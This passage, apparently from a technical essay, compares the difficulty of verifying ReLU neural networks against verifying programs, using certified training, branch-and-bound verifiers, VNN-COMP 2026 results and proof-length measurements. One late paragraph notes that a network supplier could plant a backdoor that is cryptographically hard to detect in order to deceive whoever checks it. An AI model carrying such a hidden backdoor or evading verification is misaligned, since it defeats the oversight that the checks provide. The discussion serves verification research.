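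This lowers accuracy. Mirman and colleagues give figures from 2021 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best certified accuracy was 60.5%. This is the share of test images that the network labelled correctly and for which a verifier proved that no permitted change would alter the label. The best ordinary networks labelled more than 95% correctly, but without such a proof.

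The three-point theorem of Mirman and colleagues can explain little of the gap, though they attribute it to the limits of interval arithmetic. The theorem requires proofs right up to the boundary between two classes, whereas certified training uses a fixed small box around each image. The approximation theorem suggests that networks with much better bounds exist. Training may fail to find these networks, or the networks may be too large.

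Certified training, like the seL4 teams' work, prepares a system for verification before anyone attempts the proof. But the seL4 developers could simplify a data structure and know that the kernel would still work, while people training a network can only change its weights and measure the effect on examples. The kernel stayed about as fast as its competitors, but the certified networks were much less accurate than ordinary ones.

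### Invariants and contracts for networks

Verifying a single pass through a feedforward network needs no invariant, but verifying a controller in a feedback loop does. An invariant here is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Suppose the state x is a single number and each step replaces it with 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.25. If x is between 0 and 1, the next x is between 0.25 and 0.75, so x never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Checking an ordinary safety property of a single step therefore proves safety for all time, although someone still has to find the invariant, as with programs.

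A whole network can also have a contract. If a verifier has proved a bound on a network's output, engineers can use that bound when they verify the software around it. Dividing the network itself into parts with contracts is harder. Take the hidden layer of the max network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2) and h3 = ReLU(−x2). A good contract for the unit square is

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 and h3 ≥ 0

The first layer satisfies the contract because h1 + h2 is the larger of x1 and x2. The contract is then enough to prove that y = h1 + h2 − h3 is at most 1. Intervals give a weaker contract, that h1 and h2 are each at most 1, which only proves y ≤ 2.

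We can write the better contract because we know what each neuron is for: h2 carries x2, and h1 adds the amount by which x1 exceeds x2. Nobody knows what each of the 50 neurons in a hidden layer of a collision-avoidance network is for. The values a layer can produce always have an exact description, but it may need exponentially many pieces, one for each activation pattern that occurs. Without a short contract between layers, the cases in one layer multiply with those in the next, as paths do in a program without contracts.

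Language models might help find such contracts, but their success with software is weak evidence for this. In source code, a model can often infer what the programmer intended from names, comments and the purposes of functions. A trained network's weights contain no such explanations, and nobody specified what each neuron should do.

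## How hard are the networks that people verify in practice?

Complete verifiers often settle queries on networks with far too many activation patterns to try one by one. The winner of the 2026 competition for network verifiers settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. That is much better than the worst-case results suggest, but the competitors helped choose the queries, and many of the networks had been trained to be easy to verify.

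### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use a method called *branch and bound*:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's sum over the allowed inputs.
2. Simplify the stable neurons, whose bounds show that they are always active or always inactive.
3. Relax each unstable neuron by letting its output lie anywhere in the triangle around its graph, and bound the network's output.
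4. If the bound excludes every unsafe output, close this case. If not, run the real network on a promising input, and stop if the output is unsafe.
5. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron, split the case into one where it is active and one where it is inactive, and repeat from step 1 for each.

Take this network, with both inputs between −1 and 1 and any output above 5.5 unsafe:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + 2) + ReLU(x2 − 2)

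Four ReLUs give 16 patterns. The third sum is always between 1 and 3, so that neuron is active, and the fourth is always between −3 and −1, so that neuron is inactive. This leaves 4 patterns. The first two sums can each be anything from −2 to 2. For a sum s with those bounds, the top edge of the triangle is (s + 2)/2, so

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 + 2) = 2·x1 + 4

which can be as high as 6. That does not prove the network safe. The relaxed problem reaches 6 at (1, 1), for example, but the real network returns only 5 there, so (1, 1) is not a counterexample either. The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron:

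| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 3 | 5 | Closed |
| First neuron active | 2.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3 | 6 | Split again |
| First active, second active | 3·x1 + 2 | 5 | Closed |
| First active, second inactive | 2·x1 + x2 + 2 | 5 | Closed |

The network is safe. The first row covers two activation patterns at once, because its bound holds whether the second neuron is active or inactive. In a larger network, settling a case early can remove millions of patterns from the search.

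The margin also affects the amount of work. If only outputs above 6.5 were unsafe, the first bound would have been enough. If outputs above 4.5 were unsafe, running the network on (1, 1) would have ended the search immediately.

The bounds in the table come from replacing each ReLU with a linear expression and maximising the result over the square. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, does the same for deep networks, working back from the output to the input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain its two refinements in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. First, ReLU(s) is at least a·s for every slope a between 0 and 1, so the verifier can adjust each neuron's slope to tighten the bound. Second, the verifier uses multipliers to add the conditions from earlier splits to the bound, which avoids solving a linear program for each case. A graphics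 processor (GPU) can then bound thousands of cases at once.

### Counting unstable neurons

The limit of 2^m cases depends only on m, the number of unstable neurons, which depends on the allowed inputs as well as the network. If x1 in the example could vary only between 0.45 and 0.55, and x2 only between 0.05 and 0.15, the first sum would be between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. Every neuron would then be stable, so no split would be necessary.

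A query about small changes to one input can be easy even for a very large network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. The same verifier settled only 123 of 200 queries on two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. This comparison shows that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, although it is inexact because transformers contain nonlinear functions besides ReLU and their queries had a shorter time limit.

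A tool called Relusplitter tests the effect of unstable neurons more directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more of them. In the example above, ReLU(x1 + 2) is always active, but we could replace it with

ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + 2

which has the same value on every allowed input and contains two unstable neurons instead of none. The function and the specification stay the same, yet the verifier may have to do more splitting. The 2026 competition included 120 queries on original and rewritten networks. The two leading verifiers settled all of them, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 94.

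The number of unstable neurons is still only a rough guide to difficulty, since 2^m is an upper limit. Some unstable neurons barely affect the output, and a verifier may never need to split on them.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, also splits on neurons. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its sum s and one for its output h, and at first ignores the rule that h = ReLU(s). The simplex method finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If some h differs from ReLU(s), Reluplex changes s or h so that they match, restores the linear constraints, and continues. It splits on a neuron only when such repairs keep failing.

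For example, a network might compute y = h1 − h2, where h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). The input x is between 0 and 1, and outputs of at least 0.5 are unsafe. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The value y = 0 is too low for an unsafe output, so the simplex method raises h1 to 0.5, which makes y = 0.5.
2. Now h1 is 0.5 but its sum is still 0. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5, which means raising x to 0.5.
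3. The other sum is now −0.5, and h2 = 0 is the correct output for it. Every constraint holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

Reluplex found it without splitting on either neuron.

Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Each of the 45 collision-avoidance networks has 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never give that advice when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries did not finish.

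The competition still uses these networks. It checks four properties on all 45 and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Each query has a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186, finding 139 safe and 47 unsafe. α,β-CROWN settled most of the queries in less than three seconds each.

Better hardware accounts for some of this progress, since all three verifiers used GPUs, but nnenum settled 183 without a GPU. Developers have also had nine years to tune their tools on these networks, so the results may overstate how well the tools would do on new networks of the same size.

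### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks, or sets of related queries, in the main track. By 2026 the track had grown to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, covering 467 networks. The time limits for one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours.

These eight benchmarks show the range of results:

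| Benchmark | Networks | Time per query | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 300 ReLUs | 116 s | 186 | 186 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 ReLUs | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU (3-SAT formulas) | Up to about 700 ReLUs | About 100 s | 100 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million parameters | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 200 | 160 |
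| CORA (images) | 1,750 ReLUs | 30 s on average | 180 | 152 |
| Challenging Certified Training (images) | Convolutional networks | 6 min on average | 60 | 38 |
| ViT (images) | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 100 s | 200 | 123 |

Across all 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries, Vibecheck came second with 92% (3,108 queries), and PyRAT settled 79%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

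The 94% figure depends heavily on the mix of queries. SafeNLP supplied almost a third of them, all on small networks with one hidden layer. Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN did not settle, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks.

SuperSimple, a tool that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, shows how much splitting contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A good guess is often enough to find a counterexample, but most of the proofs needed more than one round of bounds.

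### Wrong answers and unchecked proofs

When two tools disagree, the one that reports "unsafe" has to supply a counterexample. The organisers run the network on it, and if the output is unsafe, every tool that reported "safe" loses points. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns.

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark in which the designers hid counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers.

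Rounding causes some disputes. A counterexample must now satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output misses the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but tools that reported "safe" are not penalized.

A "safe" verdict comes with no proof, so it is accepted unless somebody finds a counterexample. The results for SobolBox show how weak this check can be. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports "safe" if those outputs are safe. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, because the search may miss the worst input. SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks, including one where 59 of the 60 correct answers were "safe".

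The same problem affects the transformer benchmark. The tool ACT reported all 200 queries safe, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of them safe. The benchmark's designers had already removed most queries with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "safe" would probably have scored well too. ACT may use a better method, but its score alone is not good evidence of that. The organisers hope to eventually require a proof with every "safe" verdict.

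### Networks trained for certification

Certified training is supposed to make networks easy to verify, and it largely does. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 queries. Here ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel value between 0 and 1:

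| Images and ε | Network | Correct without changes | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

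The 95% includes images that the network mislabels even without a change, and these need no search. The more accurate networks also tended to cause more timeouts. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the wide network labelled more images correctly than the standard one, but the verifier proved fewer of them robust and timed out more than twice as often. In that row, more than half of the gap between 85.37% and 60.28% consists of images the verifier could not settle.

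The 60 competition queries came from these networks, and Kaulen deliberately included many queries that are slow to verify. α,β-CROWN's result of 38 out of 60 therefore shows how it does on difficult cases, not on typical images.

The competition provides much less evidence about large networks trained in the ordinary way. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using a verifier's bounds, and the SafeNLP and transformer networks were trained on adversarial examples. CORA includes ordinarily trained networks alongside certified ones, but 127 of its 152 settled queries were unsafe, so its results mostly concern finding counterexamples.

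### Spreading the work over several processors

Branch and bound is easy to run in parallel because different processors can work on different cases, but this does little to offset exponential growth. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, 1,024 processors can handle only ten more unstable neurons than one processor can in the same time.

Memory is another obstacle because a verifier normally has to fit the network and its bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting the network and bounds between two GPUs. Most of their results are bounds rather than complete proofs.

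- *Tensor parallelism* divides both the weights and the matrices used to compute bounds. On a network with 262,144 ReLUs in one hidden layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from about 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The bounds remain valid, but they become looser with depth, because the method falls back on interval arithmetic for some neurons. On three networks for handwritten digits, the lower bounds differed from the single-GPU ones by less than a millionth with two layers, by 5.6 with four, and by 792 with six.
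- *Fully sharded data parallelism* divides only the weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. The bounds are identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. Combined with branch and bound, this method produced one complete "safe" verdict, for a large CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition.

The second method's apparent 27-fold advantage disappeared when the researchers noticed that the two setups had been processing different workloads. They also found that the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory used during branch and bound, so dividing the weights is of limited help for complete verification.

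### Worst-case hardness and the choice of benchmarks

The 100 networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark encode 3-SAT formulas in much the same way as the one-layer reduction, and four verifiers settled every one. This does not contradict the hardness proofs, because the formulas are random and have at most 100 variables, and an ordinary SAT solver usually handles formulas of that size in well under a second. The results give no evidence about larger or harder formulas.

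The choice of benchmarks makes the other results look better in some ways and worse in others. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed 7 of the 24. Designers also simplify networks so that verifiers can handle them. For instance, they gave the transformers fewer layers and attention heads, and replaced most of an object detector with a much smaller network. However, the designers of several image benchmarks removed the queries that simple bounds could settle, which makes the verifiers look worse than they would on a random sample. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of how often verification succeeds on networks in general.

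Even so, the results show that many trained networks are far easier to verify than the worst case. Random noise in the weights does not remove the worst-case hardness, so these networks must be easy for a more specific reason. The most likely reasons are that they have few unstable neurons and wide safety margins, both of which certified training encourages. But verifiers time out on small transformers and on the more accurate certified networks, which shows that exponential search is also a practical problem, even for networks far smaller than the largest in use.

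## Is NP-hardness a better position than undecidability?

NP-hardness is a better position than undecidability for questions about a single pass through a ReLU network, but the advantage is smaller than the words "decidable" and "undecidable" suggest. Much of the advantage depends on the network being small enough to search, and it doesn't extend to questions about what happens after the network produces its output.

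The argument that NP-hardness is the better position is that a complete network verifier can always split on another unstable neuron when it gets stuck. After at most 2^n cases for n ReLUs, it has either a counterexample or a proof. The neurons determine the list of cases, so nobody needs to invent an invariant. A program verifier that cannot find an invariant may unroll a loop forever, and for every sound program verifier there are safe programs that it will never report as safe. Complete network verification is certain to end, and better solvers shorten the search, as they have done for the collision-avoidance networks since 2017.

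### Finite memory

Undecidability requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program that uses b bits, including its input and its current position in the code, has at most 2^b states. A verifier can therefore decide whether the program is safe by running it for 2^b steps from every permitted starting state, just as it can for a repeated network on real hardware.

The like-for-like comparison is between ReLU networks and programs with finite memory. Deciding whether a program with b bits of memory is safe is PSPACE-complete if those b bits count toward the length of the instance, while the same question for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Every problem in coNP is also in PSPACE, and most researchers believe that PSPACE contains harder ones, but nobody has proved it. Verification is therefore proven to be harder for programs than for networks when the programs have unbounded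 memory, but only conjectured to be harder when their memory is finite.

A difference remains in how much work it takes to confirm a violation. This program has no input and one 64-bit variable:

```
x ← 0
repeat:
    x ← x + 1        (after the largest value, x returns to 0)
until x = 0
assert false
```

The program is unsafe, but a computer running a billion loop iterations per second would take 585 years to reach the assertion. Confirming a counterexample for a collision-avoidance network takes one forward pass, which uses about 13,000 multiplications.

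This advantage comes from the absence of loops and is not specific to networks. The safety question for a loop-free program with a fixed number of bits is also in coNP, because one short run confirms a violation. A network that runs repeatedly on its own output does not have it. The finite-memory objection is therefore correct, and the remaining advantage is that short computations are easier to verify than long ones.

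If the comparison uses real computers for programs, it has to use them for networks too. Rounding leaves the reachability query NP-complete for linear specifications, but makes it less clear which function the verifier should check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not record that order, and parallel hardware can make results vary between runs. They also cite researchers who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

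### Guarantees that take too long

A promise to finish after 2^n steps is worthless when n is large. Suppose a verifier can settle a billion cases per second and has to examine every combination of its unstable neurons:

| Unstable neurons | Time for all cases |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days |
| 60 | 37 years |
| 100 | 40 trillion years |

The last figure is almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. The finite-memory method for programs fails in the same way, because one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

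In practice, a network verifier rarely has to examine every case, because one bound can exclude many of them. Its success therefore comes from good bounds and easy networks, not from the guarantee that it will finish. With a time limit, a complete verifier can end with "safe", "unsafe" or no answer, just as an incomplete one can.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, for example, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the verifier Marabou that records proofs on 180 collision-avoidance queries, with five hours and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. The method is complete in theory, but it settled 123 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. A second version, which discards unneeded parts of the proof as it runs, settled 151 and ran out of time on the other 29.

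The guarantee still has some value here. The second version settled 28 more queries through better bookkeeping alone, without any new discovery about the networks. More time, more memory or a better algorithm would eventually settle the remaining 29. When a program verifier fails, more computing power may never help, and somebody may have to find a new invariant. This difference matters for queries slightly too hard for current tools, but it has no practical effect on a query that would take trillions of years.

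### The length of proofs

A correct program might be easier to verify than a safe network, even though verifying programs in general is undecidable. The person who writes a correct loop usually knows why it is correct and can often write the reason in one line, as with the program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. Safe networks cannot all have short certificates unless NP = coNP.

In the worst case, however, programs are harder to verify than networks. In any system of computer-checkable proofs, some safe programs have no proof, for the same reason that no algorithm can find an invariant for every safe program. Every safe network has a proof, though it may have up to 2^n leaves. Programs are easier to verify only when somebody designed them to be correct and knows why they are correct.

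Measurements by Isac and colleagues show how long network proofs are in practice. Besides the list of multipliers, or *vector*, for every leaf, each proof contains vectors for *lemmas*, which are tighter bounds on neurons that the verifier derived along the way. Many lemmas turn out to be unnecessary, and the researchers remove them in two steps:

1. Starting from the contradiction at each leaf, keep only the lemmas whose bounds it uses, then the lemmas that those depend on, and so on.
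2. Drop any lemma that the contradiction can do without. In their example, a leaf's multipliers show that a sum is at most −2, although it has to equal 0. One lemma had lowered an upper bound from 1 to 0. Without that lemma the sum could reach −1, which still contradicts 0, so the lemma can go.

The table gives the average number of vectors per proof for safe queries that every version of the verifier solved:

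| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Vectors before | Vectors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 |
| Certificates for control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 |
| Sentences (SafeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 |

For a collision-avoidance network, each vector has about 600 entries, one for each equation that describes the network. The average shortened proof, written out in full, would contain about 32 million numbers, although many may be zero, compared with about 13,000 weights in the network itself. This average excludes the hardest queries, for which the original version ran out of memory.

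The digit network has almost six times as many ReLUs as a collision-avoidance network, but its proofs are about a sixth as long. One likely reason is that the digit queries cover small changes to one image, whereas the collision-avoidance queries cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

A long proof can still be useful if a computer can check it quickly. For the collision-avoidance networks, removing lemmas cut the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8, while verification took about five minutes. For the digit network, checking the original proofs took 27 minutes and finding them took 21. Removing lemmas cut the checking time to less than five minutes.

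Proofs about software can also be long. The largely agent-written proof of the xv6 kernel has about 240 lines for each line of code, roughly nine times the ratio for seL4. A line of proof and a vector of multipliers are too different to compare directly. The clearer difference is that an invariant explains why a program works, and programmers can often reuse the invariant when they change the program. Fifty thousand vectors explain very little, and the verifier may have to start again if the weights change.

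Abstraction might provide shorter proofs for networks. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Any verifier can check the smaller network. If it is safe, the method produces one proof of its safety and another that its outputs include all of the original's. seL4's developers similarly connected their C code to a simpler specification, but here an algorithm chooses the simplification. The method helps only if the network has a much smaller version that is still precise enough to prove the property.

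### Classes and single systems

Both theorems concern whole classes of systems, and neither settles how hard any particular system is to verify. The size of a program is a poor guide, for example. An automatic analyser proved the absence of runtime errors in 250,000 lines of flight-control software within hours, but nobody can verify these four lines:

```
n ← 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n ← n + 2
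assert false
```

The program is safe exactly when every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach made essentially this conjecture in 1742, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

A network can be just as hard. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. A computer can write "two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give RSA-2048" as a 3-SAT formula, and the one-layer reduction turns that formula into a network with tens of millions of ReLUs. The network is certainly unsafe, because mathematicians know the number has factors, but nobody has published an unsafe input, which would reveal the factors.

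Nobody trains networks to factor numbers this way, so the example does not show that useful networks are hard to verify. Worst-case hardness does matter when a network's supplier may want to deceive the person checking it, because the supplier can deliberately choose a hard instance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites work showing that someone can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If a developer instead trains a network to be easy to verify, worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how difficult verifying it will be.

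Engineers can thus influence how hard their own systems are to verify. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4 as a sign of progress and proposes verifying the designs of AI systems as well, especially systems built from components. Guarantees about the components would combine into guarantees about the whole system. This is a good reason not to treat undecidability as an obstacle to verifying every AI system. The approach helps less with a large trained network inside such a system, because nobody designed the network's layers as components with separate purposes.

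### The limits of specifications

The decidability result covers only properties that somebody can write as constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Some of the limits come from current tools. VNN-LIB, the usual specification language, can describe only one network at a time, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so it cannot express that two networks always agree. That property is decidable, and a language that could describe both networks would solve the problem. Cordeiro and colleagues also note that one line of mathematics describing a robustness property can become a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, with no formal definition of what those lines mean.

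Other properties have no mathematical definition in any language. A classifier should be right on the inputs it will receive in use, but usually nobody can define that set. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications approximate it with small regions around the training examples. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. If a verifier proved a network robust around every image, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs would cover less than one part in 10^543 of all possible inputs. Most of the remaining inputs are noise, but they also include almost every digit that anyone will write in future.

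Even a simple input can be difficult to describe. Suppose a network takes the answer to a yes-or-no question as 0 or 1. Allowing only these two values requires an "or" in the specification, and Cordeiro and colleagues say that each "or" makes verification require much more computation. Users therefore usually allow every value from 0 to 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 would be a false alarm because 0.97 doesn't correspond to any answer. The 3-SAT reduction needed extra neurons because its inputs could also take values between 0 and 1.

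Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof of a whole system into three steps:

1. The network has some property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. The network then behaves correctly on the real objects that those numbers represent.
3. The software around the network is then correct too.

The NP-completeness result applies only to the first step. Cordeiro and colleagues cite it to explain why proving safety is harder than finding a violation, but they focus mainly on how the steps connect. They list five features that verification tools need, such as precise languages, proof certificates and guarantees that extend to the actual implementation. No current tool has all five, and a faster search would not add them.

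### Guarantees about the physical world

A proof that a car's network produces a certain output does not show that the car will avoid a crash. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies obstacles that arise before a verifier begins its search. A model of the traffic around a partly automated car may not include the right number of other road users, and tasks such as recognising a pedestrian can be hard or impossible to specify formally. The size of the networks and their input spaces is a further problem.

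Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic. They want AI systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee based on a specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where possible, overestimate the range of what could happen. They argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence for dangerous systems, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions may change after the test.

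Their proposal does not depend on complete verification. The guarantee may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that approaches the true value as computing power increases. An estimate can be useful when an exact answer would take too long, but it is much weaker than a proof because it may still be far off when the computation stops.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues against relying on world models. The speaker compares the demands of modelling biological harm to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider this a substitute for other AI safety work.

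The talk's criticism is strongest for broad properties such as "this molecule will not harm people". Nobody can currently write a precise model for that property, so there is no instance to give to a verifier, and the complexity of verification does not matter. The criticism is weaker for narrow properties with well-tested models, such as the distance between two aircraft over the next minute.

Adding a world model changes the verification problem, even if the model is good. A world model usually describes many steps, so the problem can become undecidable again if the number of steps is unbounded and the arithmetic is exact. If the model is nonlinear or includes probabilities, the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks no longer applies. The advantage of ReLU network verification over undecidable program verification is therefore most secure for questions about a single output, which are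 often not the ones that matter most for safety.
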